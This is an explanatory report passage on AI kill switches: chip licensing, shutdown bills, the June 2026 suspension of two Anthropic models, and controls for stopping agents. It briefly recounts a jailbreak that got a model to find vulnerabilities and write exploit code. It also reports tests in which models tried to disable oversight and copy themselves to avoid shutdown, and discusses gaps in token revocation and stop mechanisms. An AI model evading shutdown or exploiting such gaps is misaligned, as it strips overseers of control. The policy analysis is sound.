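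The chips would also stop working if they lost contact with the authority and their licenses ran out. Petrie would make each license last long enough, perhaps several days, for operators to restore the connection or bring in new licenses by satellite or on a storage device. This would help in a network outage but not in a power failure, because a block's allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. After even a brief power cut, every chip in a data center would need new licenses before it could do any work.

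The authority would also have to issue many licenses. In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each, all renewing twice a day. That comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 a second, not counting any surge in requests after an outage.

Defective blocks could also cause false stops. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of breaking during the chip's life, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would have at least one failure and might calculate incorrectly or stop, unless they could work around it. A design error shared by all the blocks would be much worse, and a software update could not fix it because it would be in the circuitry. Petrie recommends using several different block designs, which makes it less likely that one trick would unlock every block. This helps less against false stops, because a fault in any one design could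 still stop the chip.

Petrie leaves open who should decide which chips get licenses, though he mentions national regulators and groups of countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda that supports building an off switch for AI, lists the security of the switch as an unanswered question. One risk it lists is that a dangerous AI system could use the switch to shut down other AI systems.

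### Nvidia's case against kill switches

China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over concerns that someone could track its H20 chips and turn them off remotely, according to Fortune (2025). In August the company published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which states that its chips have no kill switches and should never have them. It argues that a built-in switch would be a "gift to hackers" and a single point of failure. It also cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption device that gave officials a way to read private messages. Researchers soon found flaws in the device.

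Nvidia compares a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake. The Texas dealer had something close to that, and the police account of what happened supports Nvidia's warning. Nvidia accepts remote-wipe features on phones because they are optional and the user controls them. But this standard rules out any effective remote stop for stolen chips, because a smuggler could turn off any switch that met it.

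Nvidia's statement is most persuasive against a secret switch that a single key could trigger. Petrie's design is not secret, and a chip's owner would know that the chip needs licenses. Nvidia also had a commercial interest in reassuring Chinese customers. Still, Petrie's chips would depend on an outside authority, so Nvidia's concern about single points of failure applies to them too.

### What the Chip Security Act requires

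In the United States, the dispute over kill switches has become part of the debate over the Chip Security Act, a bill to combat the smuggling of advanced chips to China. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who helped develop the bill, originally wanted rules that would also prevent unlicensed chips from starting up.

As introduced in May 2025, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) required exported chips to have a way of verifying their location. It also directed the Commerce Department to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips, and to require any further mechanisms the department considered appropriate. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law took this to include a kill switch or a deliberate reduction in performance.

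A House committee approved a rewritten bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. In June, Representative Bill Huizenga offered a version of it as an amendment to the annual defense bill. His amendment, U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), requires a reliable way to detect whether exported chips have gone somewhere forbidden. This could be a periodic inspection, a company's attestation that it still has its chips, or a signal exchanged with a trusted server to estimate a chip's location, so it does not have to be built into the chip. The Commerce Department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

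The amendment does not require anyone to disable a chip. It states that it does not direct the department to require mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing would make a chip work only in certain places). It no longer includes the study of ways to modify illegally acquired chips.

Both sides have overstated this. CyberScoop's opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, which is mainly about a separate bill on AI models, claims that the Chip Security Act mandates a kill switch in chips. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But saying that a law does not direct an official to do something is weaker than banning it. The amendment also lets the department require enhanced mechanisms later and preserves its powers under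 other laws. A future official might argue that these provisions allow a kill switch, although the amendment's wording would give chipmakers a good counterargument.

Supporters of tracking have found the rewritten bill too slow. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, notes that the deadline for the basic requirement grew from 180 days to a year. A dishonest owner could also prepare for periodic inspections if they were predictable. The industry's main trade association opposed the tracking requirements as untested and potentially infeasible. Yet Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) cites Foster as saying that Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet them. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

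On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data center chips. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach the Chip Security Act to the final defense bill, with minimal changes. Congress had not yet passed the defense bill.

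Tracking avoids the risk of wrongly disabling a chip, but it does little more than show where a smuggled chip has gone. If the chip is in a country that will not return it, the new owner can keep using it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). The law would require licenses to operate advanced chips, and each chip would have to check its license before going online.

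## Government shutdown orders for AI models

A government can stop an AI model by ordering the company that runs it to cut off users' access, which requires no special circuitry in the chips. In June 2026, the US government gave the US developer Anthropic such an order for two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order barred only foreigners from using them, but Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign, so it suspended both models for everyone. A bill introduced the following month, the AI Kill Switch Act, would give the government a dedicated power to order shutdowns.

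### The letter of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted partners could use it, for defensive security work.

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. It required the company, until further notice, to get a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (Bloomberg, 2026). The requirement also covered transfers to Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick warned of an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain or use the models, according to Reuters,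 which had seen a copy of the letter (Freifeld, 2026).

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company could not reliably verify nationality in real time. According to IsDown's *We've suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic posted notice of the suspension at 8:50 p.m., about three and a half hours after the letter arrived. Anthropic's older models kept working.

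The two models came back in stages. On June 26 Lutnick dropped the license requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time." The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic restored worldwide access the next day.

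### Disputed evidence

The government acted because of a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities. The model also wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had demonstrated the jailbreak and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the department's Center for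 AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this kind of assessment.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening as the order, called it a misunderstanding. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. If so, attackers could still get the same help elsewhere after Fable 5 was cut off. But Anthropic compared the models only on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. On harder targets, the same technique might have gotten more out of Fable 5 than out of weaker models.

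More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards used before the order and those used after it, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is hard to reconcile with Kessler's account, although strong safeguards can still have a gap. Anthropic closed this gap with an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

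Neither Anthropic's posts nor Kessler's reported testimony includes the Amazon report or the government's assessment. Kessler would not confirm whether Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. Another anonymous source, a person close to Anthropic, told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. Without the documents, outsiders can't judge whether the jailbreak was as serious as Sacks claimed.

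### What customers lost

The cutoff quickly reached the companies that resell Anthropic's models. Amazon's cloud service revoked access "for all users in all regions" at Anthropic's request, according to IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). GitHub (2026) removed Fable 5 from its Copilot coding assistant. The web host Netlify warned that requests for the model through its gateway were failing, according to Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026). Any program that called Fable 5 by name would have stopped getting responses unless it had a substitute set up.

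Cosmic, a software company whose customers run AI agents on its platform, arranged a fallback. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* says that it automatically moved every agent that used Fable 5 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, with "zero downtime." Cosmic is promoting its own service here, and it does not report how well the agents worked on the older model. After the suspension ended, the agents stayed on Opus 4.8 until their owners switched them back, so the effects outlasted the order for any owner who did not notice.

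Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government on June 23 after its developers in Canada lost access to the models, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential" and argued that it could never regain the lost competitive ground. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* quotes Legion as saying it had lost the tool "at the center of its development." The word "existential" seems exaggerated, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days when Legion lost it, and any rival using it lost it too.

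The suspension probably did less damage because the model was new and Anthropic's older models were still available. If the government had suspended a model that businesses had relied on for a year, many more agents would have needed a replacement, and their owners would have had no time to test one.

### A stop wider than the order

Lutnick's stated concern was foreign military intelligence, but his order covered every foreign person in the world, and Anthropic's shutdown covered everybody.

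Anthropic went further than the order because it had no way to block only foreigners. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have missed foreigners in the United States and cut off Americans abroad. Many people also reach the models through another company's product, in which case Anthropic may know only that company and not its users. An AI agent has no nationality, so a provider would have to find out who it works for.

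If 10 million people use a model and an order bars 6 million of them based on nationality, shutting down the model also cuts off the 4 million permitted users. A quick nationality check that wrongly rejects 5 percent of permitted users and wrongly admits 1 percent of barred ones would cut off only 200,000 permitted users, but 60,000 barred users would keep their access. If the provider could face penalties for each of those 60,000, it may still prefer to shut everyone out. A government that wants a narrower shutdown therefore has to tolerate some errors, at least for the first few days.

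The total shutdown had one security advantage over a nationality check, because it also blocked any foreign spy who might have passed the check by using an American's account.

*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advice to clients from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, tells AI companies to assess whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such controls would make it easier to apply the next order only to the people it names. They would also require millions of people to prove who they are, and would give governments a ready way to exclude people by nationality.

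Controls on behavior avoid this problem. Anthropic's new classifier blocks a type of request regardless of who sends it, but the company took more than two weeks to develop it, review the evidence and reach an agreement with the government. A cruder control, such as sending every security-related request to an older model, might have been possible within hours. The letter did not allow this because it restricted the models as a whole.

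### A plausible law without a standard

Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, analyzed the order three days after it arrived and found its legal basis plausible. US export law covers technology as well as goods, and treats sharing controlled technology with a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The Commerce Department can also impose a license requirement immediately by sending a company an "is-informed" letter, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

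Whether the law reaches this far depends on what the order controls. Model weights, the billions of numbers that make up a model, are the clearest case of technology. But the model runs on a server and ordinary users never receive its weights, so a control on weights would mainly exclude Anthropic's foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that these employees might include the people needed to fix the jailbreak. The government could argue instead that some of a model's answers, such as help with a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That argument would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's safeguards did not work, which is disputed.

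The law is least clear on whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the House thought existing law did not cover it. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that the Commerce Department published advice in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export.

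The department's legal grounds were not yet public when Rozenshtein wrote. The law firm Mayer Brown later identified two: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a rule about military intelligence users. The rule is tied to particular countries, including China and Russia. According to the firm, the department had never used these grounds to require a license for every foreign person.

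Rozenshtein's larger criticism is that the letter set no standard. It did not establish how serious a jailbreak must be before the government acts, or what evidence the company may see. A company also does not know in advance which repair will satisfy the government. Kessler told Congress that such letters need no formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review license applications. The worldwide restriction therefore took less formal review than a license for one customer would have.

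A published standard would also guard against favoritism. Earlier in 2026, the government had put Anthropic on a national security blacklist because the company would not let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. These facts do not prove that the June order was retaliation, but without a published standard, the government cannot easily show that it would have treated a competitor the same way.

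A law could define the standard beforehand, allow an immediate order and require a quick review afterward. This would let the government act on a jailbreak that somebody could exploit that night, when a public consultation lasting months would be useless. Anthropic itself says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law. Kessler seemed content with the existing power. He told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the government's voluntary program for sharing new models before release. That threat makes the program less than fully voluntary.

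### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23. They cited the recent intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the AI company Hugging Face, although the draft was dated July 13, before either company had disclosed the intrusion (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give the new powers to the secretary of homeland security, acting through the director of CISA, the cybersecurity agency.

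The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing, at US cloud prices. A company is covered if it offers such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year. As written, they exclude a company with a very powerful model and few sales. The bill also does little about models whose weights anyone can download, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people run.

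Covered companies would have to be able to do four things:

- stop the model from producing answers
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

When Homeland Security writes the detailed rules, it must consider milder measures, such as slowing a system down, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It must also consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The milder measures could prevent a repeat of June, when Anthropic could comply quickly only by cutting off everyone, but the bill doesn't require the department to adopt them.

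An emergency order could be issued only after a "covered incident" has happened. One kind is unintended behavior by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. Kinds that require no damage include interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, a system hiding its abilities or actions from a monitoring mechanism, and "loss of control," in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, "loss of control" could cover a harmless error by an AI customer service agent. The main protection against overreach is that any order must be proportionate to the incident.

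After an order, the company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would verify compliance and report to Congress. The table compares the procedure with what happened in June.

| | June 2026 order | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce secretary | Homeland security secretary, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence |
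| Grounds | Risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models | A covered incident has occurred |
| Who learns of it | Anthropic, by private letter | The company, its users and Congress |
| How to contest it | Apply for a license or sue | Petition the department within 48 hours, or go to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| How it ends | When the commerce secretary decides | Not specified |

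A petition would not suspend the order, and if the department did not answer within five days, the petition would fail automatically. Only the AI company could use this procedure, so a customer like Legion would need another legal route. The bill also sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting it, much like the existing AI rules that Perez criticized for not addressing how to resume after a shutdown.

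The maximum fine is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. A company earning more than $7.3 billion a year from a model takes in over $20 million a day, so paying the fine might be cheaper than shutting the model down. The department could also ask the attorney general to take the company to court.

### Incidents the bill might miss

The bill exempts incidents that occur during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled setting to find its flaws. The exemption makes sense because companies would have less incentive to run demanding tests if every alarming result could bring a shutdown order.

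But the Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal OpenAI test involving an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether the bill would cover it. A lawyer could argue that the test was no longer controlled once the agents reached another company's computers. A simple amendment could settle this by applying the exemption only while a test stays within its intended boundaries.

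The bill fits the Fable 5 case even less well. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, says the bill addresses the problems behind both episodes and that the government had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. But researchers found the jailbreak by testing the model, and nobody has reported that it caused deaths or major damage. Jailbreaking is also a person misusing a model, which is different from the model slipping out of control. Homeland Security would probably have had no covered incident to base an order on.

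The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development when its actions present an "imminent catastrophic risk," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would also license independent organizations to assess AI companies, which could supply the technical evidence that nobody outside saw in June. Because officials would be acting on a prediction rather than a past event, they would be more likely to stop development by mistake than under Lieu's bill.

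As of November 26, the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended in early January.

### Whether a required switch is a backdoor

The opinion article in CyberScoop that misdescribed the Chip Security Act argues that the kill switch this bill requires is a backdoor, a weakness deliberately built into a system. The article predicts that attackers will look for the switch and that defenders will fail to protect it "more often than not." Because banks, power grids and water systems are starting to use AI agents, an attacker who captured the switch could disrupt all of them. The article concludes that Congress would be solving one security problem by creating another.

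CyberScoop compares a kill switch to the Clipper Chip, the flawed encryption device that Nvidia also cites, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The Clipper Chip put private messages at risk, while a captured kill switch would take services offline. People notice an outage quickly and can usually reverse it, but nobody can make a stolen message secret again. However, an outage at a water company can injure people.

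A more serious weakness in the argument is that any company that runs a model on servers can already shut it down. Anthropic cut off two models for all its users on the evening it received the letter, though no law required it to have a kill switch. An attacker who seized a company's administrative tools could also shut down its models, much as Stryker's attackers used its tools to disable employees' devices. Under the bill, Homeland Security would send an order and the company's staff would carry it out, so the government would have no direct connection to the company's controls.

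The objection should therefore be judged by how much danger the bill adds. Suppose attackers have a 1 percent chance per year of capturing an AI company's existing controls, and the bill's new procedures raise this to 1.1 percent. If a hijacked shutdown would cost $10 billion, the expected loss for that company would rise from $100 million to $110 million a year, so the bill would add $10 million. No one, including the author who predicts that defenders will usually lose, has good figures for these quantities.

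The bill could add some risk. An impostor might send a company a forged order, and the threat of a $20 million daily fine would encourage the company to obey before checking. YouTube made a similar mistake when it acted on the false notices from Bungie's impersonator. A company can reduce this danger by calling a known official to verify the order before it acts. The bill also requires Homeland Security to publish voluntary shutdown standards. If these led every company to adopt the same software, one flaw could affect them all, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers.

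The bill requires companies to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that the Department of Homeland Security identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's terms of service. It doesn't make clear whether a company would have to obey such a request when there has been no covered incident. If it would, officials could cut off individual users for minor violations, and the bill gives those users no way to appeal.

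The CyberScoop article also questions why a foreign government would buy American AI agents that Washington can shut down. The worry is reasonable, but the June order had already shown that Washington could cut off foreign customers without this bill. A law with defined grounds for a shutdown and a court review might reassure them slightly, though the government would still have its export powers. The article instead favors mandatory red-teaming, stronger security requirements and clear liability rules. These could prevent some emergencies, but they do not provide a way to stop a system during one.

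### The supporters' case

The bill's supporters argue that no law requires AI developers to be able to shut down their own systems. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, says the bill would ensure they can do so even when a system "slips out of human control." Another supporter points to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their oversight and copy themselves to outside servers to avoid shutdown.

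This argument is stronger than the June suspension might suggest. Anthropic showed that it could withdraw a product whose software was behaving normally. Stopping a model that interferes with its monitoring or has started copies elsewhere is much harder, and a company that has never tried may not know whether it can. If the mandate made companies find out in advance, it would be useful even without a government order.

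The bill requires companies to "maintain" the shutdown capability but does not explicitly require them to test it. Homeland Security is required to verify a shutdown only after ordering one. Untested code caused outages at Google and Cloudflare. Homeland Security could add regular drills when it writes the detailed rules, including some for models running on a cloud provider's servers or inside a customer's product.

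Supporters also say control helps business. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, compares the bill to a car's brakes, which let people drive fast. Customers may well trust a system more if someone can stop it, but those who depend on it for essential work also need to know that no one will stop it without good reason. Lieu's office cites a poll in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring a guaranteed shutdown capability, but the result doesn't show whom they would trust to use it.

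## Stopping AI agents through credentials, registries and gateways

A government order can withdraw a model from all its users, but a company with one misbehaving agent needs a narrower measure. The company can cut off the agent's access to a model, cancel its login credentials, remove it from the directory where other agents find it, or block its traffic at a gateway. Each measure cuts one connection, so how much it stops depends on what the agent has already started.

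### One agent and its two helpers

Suppose a hotel chain runs a purchasing agent that restocks its hotels. The agent uses a research agent to compare prices and an ordering agent to place orders. Someone notices that the purchasing agent has misread the stock list and is requesting ten times as many mattresses as the hotels need. By then, the ordering agent has sent 12 orders to suppliers and has instructions for 30 more.

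The following table shows what each cut does if the three agents have separate model accounts and logins but share a tool gateway.

| What the chain cuts | Purchasing agent | Research and ordering agents |
|---|---|---|
| Its model access | Cannot plan its next step | Carry on |
| Its login token | Cannot use services that notice the cancellation | Carry on with their own tokens |
| Its registry entry | Gets no new work but can finish its current job | Carry on |
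| The shared tool gateway | Loses its tools | Lose their tools too |

Only the last cut prevents the 30 remaining orders, because the ordering agent already has its instructions and no longer needs the purchasing agent. A registry entry matters mainly before agents start working together, because removing an agent from the registry does not break the connections it has already made. MuleSoft, which makes software for connecting business systems, offers a registry of agents and a broker that routes each task to a suitable one.

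MuleSoft's gateway also lets administrators write rules that allow or block particular tools, so the chain could disable ordering and leave price searches running. But if an agent can reach the suppliers another way, such as by email, the gateway will not stop it.

None of the four cuts cancels the 12 orders already sent. A supplier's system checks the ordering agent's token when an order arrives and has no reason to check it again after accepting the order. Canceling an order requires a new message, which an agent that has lost its tools cannot send. The chain therefore needs a list of the orders its agents have sent, and a person or separate account with the authority to cancel them.

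Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* says of delegation, "Killing the parent does not recall the children." The article promotes its author's own catalog of 48 controls, but it is right on this point. Two of the controls would have helped the hotel chain whatever it did later. One requires a person's approval before any sensitive action, and the other caps how often an agent can act and how much it can spend.

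To stop all three agents, the chain has to know that they are working together. MuleSoft claims that its gateway carries an agent's identity through every hand-off, which would make the helpers easier to find. Stopping every helper could also interrupt work that the research agent is doing for other departments. If a helper belongs to another company, the chain can only ask that company to stop it.

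### How long a revoked token keeps working

Many login tokens are self-contained. The issuer signs a token that lists who holds it, what the holder may do and when it expires. A service can check the signature without contacting the issuer, so the check is fast and works even when the issuer's server is down. But the check does not show whether the issuer has since revoked the token. If a token is valid for 60 minutes and the issuer revokes it after 10, a service that checks only the signature and the expiry time will accept it for another 50. An agent making two requests a second could make 6,000 in that time.

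Okta, which manages logins for other companies, describes this delay in the instructions for its AI agent kill switch. An administrator has to disable three things by hand: the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that authorizes it. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but its existing ones stay valid until they expire or an administrator revokes them. Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Until then, it advises customers who need a faster response to set up their own monitoring alerts and keep a written procedure. Disabling the authorization server would also stop any other agents that use it from getting new tokens.

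The delay can apply even to permanent revocation. According to *Agent Lifecycle*, documentation from the smaller vendor GDP Labs, an agent can no longer delegate work once an administrator permanently revokes its access, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire.

A service can instead ask the issuer about the token on every request. A revocation then takes effect immediately, but if the issuer's server goes down and the services fail closed, every agent halts. (Browsers face the same choice when they check whether a web certificate is still valid.)

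Suppose 10,000 agents use 60-minute tokens and renew them halfway through. Each token always has at least 30 minutes left, so a 20-minute outage at the issuer halts no agents. But an agent that starts doing damage will keep its access for an average of 45 minutes after the issuer revokes its token. If services checked every request with the issuer, they would stop that agent at once, but the other agents would lose about 200,000 minutes of work during the outage. With one such outage and one such revocation a year, checking every request is worthwhile only if a minute of the damaging agent's activity is more than about 4,400 times as harmful as a minute of lost work.

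An agent deleting a company's records could easily pass that threshold, while one writing poor summaries would not. A company can therefore accept self-contained tokens for searches and check with the issuer before any payment or deletion. Its agents could then still search during an outage.

Shorter-lived tokens are a compromise. With 10-minute tokens renewed halfway through, the average delay falls to 7.5 minutes, but an outage longer than 5 minutes begins to halt agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has recommended using temporary credentials where possible and revoking an agent's elevated access once it completes its task, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. For example, an agent that has lost access to a payment system cannot misuse it, even if its other tokens are slow to be revoked.

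### What vendors' kill switches reach

MuleSoft sells an Agent Kill Switch that it says can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a customer's entire account. According to the company, staff can trigger the switch from MuleSoft's console, from ServiceNow, Slack or Microsoft Teams, or from another program, and it instantly revokes the agent's tokens. In a later announcement, MuleSoft claims that the stop takes effect at once across all model proxies, which are checkpoints between agents and an AI model.

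MuleSoft's instructions for administrators, *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, describe a narrower control. Software flags suspicious behavior, and a user with the right permissions reviews it and decides whether to quarantine the agent. The software doesn't quarantine agents automatically, which should reduce false stops but lets a flagged agent keep running until somebody reviews it. The quarantine blocks one agent's identity, only at model proxies where an administrator has installed the kill switch, and only on gateways that customers manage themselves. If the hotel chain quarantined its purchasing agent this way, the ordering agent could still use its own model.

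The system identifies each agent from its login token, and an administrator has to set which part of the token the detector and the kill switch each read. If the two settings differ, the detector may flag an agent under one identity while the kill switch checks for another, so the quarantine fails to stop the agent.

Users must log in with an account that has the required permissions to trigger the switch from MuleSoft's console. If a message in Slack or Teams can also trigger it, an attacker who hijacks an authorized employee's chat account may be able to halt agents, unless the system requires further verification. The risk is minor if the switch stops only a single request, but serious if it covers a company's whole account.

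MuleSoft also claims that a mistaken stop delays an agent by only a few seconds because one command restores its previous state. But it may take hours for anyone to realize that the stop was a mistake, and events outside the system will have continued in the meantime. For example, a supplier may have sold the stock it was holding for the agent. MuleSoft sensibly advises customers to practice stopping and restoring an agent that is not doing real work.

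Other products let a program stop an agent. Notion's *Update agent status* describes a command that organization administrators can use to disable or re-enable an agent. The command requires an organization's bot token with permission to change workflows. Someone who stole this token could disable working agents one after another, or re-enable one that an administrator had stopped.

A stop can also be fully automatic. ServiceNow's *Kill Switch in Now Assist AI Agents* (2026) describes software that looks for triggers that repeatedly set an agent to work on the same records. It can disable a trigger when the repetitions pass a threshold, mainly to avoid wasting money. Nobody has to log in to cause this stop, so an outsider who could make a record change repeatedly might be able to cause it deliberately.

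### A registry that everyone consults

Delisting an agent would have much more effect if other organizations refused to deal with unlisted agents. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) propose an independent legal registry that ties each agent to an identifiable person or company. They want organizations to admit only registered agents, and they describe revoking an agent's authority as a "legal kill switch."

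Such a registry would help a victim find out who is responsible for an agent. It could also stop an agent at many companies at once, which none of the vendors' controls can do. But it would be a single point of failure for every business that relied on it, and whoever controlled it could shut a competitor's agents out of much of the economy. Blycha and colleagues list the registry's governance as an open question.

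### Nvidia's hardware watchdog

Nvidia launched its Open Agent Safety Platform on September 28, 2026. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a combination of software controls and hardware monitoring. The software, OpenShell, confines each agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment that has rules about which files, tools and networks the agent may use. The hardware part, Sentry, monitors the agent from a separate processor that the agent cannot reach.

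Nvidia says Sentry can quarantine an agent within milliseconds if the agent tries to cross its software boundary, according to Business Today's *Nvidia launches Open Agent Safety Platform to keep AI agents within boundaries*. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Rallies Over 100 Partners For Open Agent Safety Platform Launch* notes that Nvidia has given few details to support this figure, and that Sentry is so far available only on Nvidia's own servers.

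Sentry quarantines agents automatically according to rules, so an attacker cannot cause a false stop simply by forging a command from a person. Whoever writes the rules controls when Sentry stops an agent. If an operator sent the same faulty rule to thousands of servers, Sentry could quarantine healthy agents on all of them before anyone noticed, much as CrowdStrike's faulty file crashed computers. Sentry's speed is still valuable against an agent that can copy confidential data in a second, because a human reviewer would be too late.

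Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* describes Sentry as a safety net, not a universal off switch. Sentry enforces boundaries set in advance, so an agent that does harm within them may continue. In the hotel example, the agent is allowed to buy mattresses, and a rule about which websites it may visit would not catch a tenfold error in the quantity. Nvidia argued in 2025 that its chips should have no kill switches, but Sentry stops agents rather than chips.

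### The British guidance of August 2026

After several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorized actions, the NCSC published interim advice on August 20. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will eventually replace it. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that the agency advises organizations to keep an emergency shutdown capability so they can rapidly "pull the plug" on an agent that behaves unexpectedly. The NCSC also wants them to be able to trace each action to a specific system or user.

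The advice leaves the shutdown switch with the organization that runs the agent. That organization still has to decide which employees may use the switch, how they prove their identity, and whether the switch also stops any helper agents.

DIGIT reports that the most robust approach for especially risky work is to run the agent in a disconnected environment, with the necessary tools and information already downloaded. This largely avoids the problem of work already sent elsewhere, because the agent cannot send any. But it also rules out many of the jobs companies want agents for, such as ordering mattresses.

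### Stop signals in what an agent reads

A website facing someone else's malicious agent does not control that agent's credentials or gateway. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* introduces KILLBENCH, a benchmark that tests whether text on a web page can make such an agent halt. Among agents that did not already refuse the harmful task, the best of four signals halted 47 percent on average, and up to 98 percent in the most favorable combination of model and setup. These figures are upper limits because the experiment ensured that the agents saw the signal, while an agent on a real website might never open the page that contains it.

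The signals also halted harmless agents. In a test on one model, agents completed 79 percent of legitimate tasks when the page contained no signal and between 1 and 48 percent when it contained one, depending on the signal. The signal that disrupted legitimate tasks least halted only 6 percent of malicious agents.

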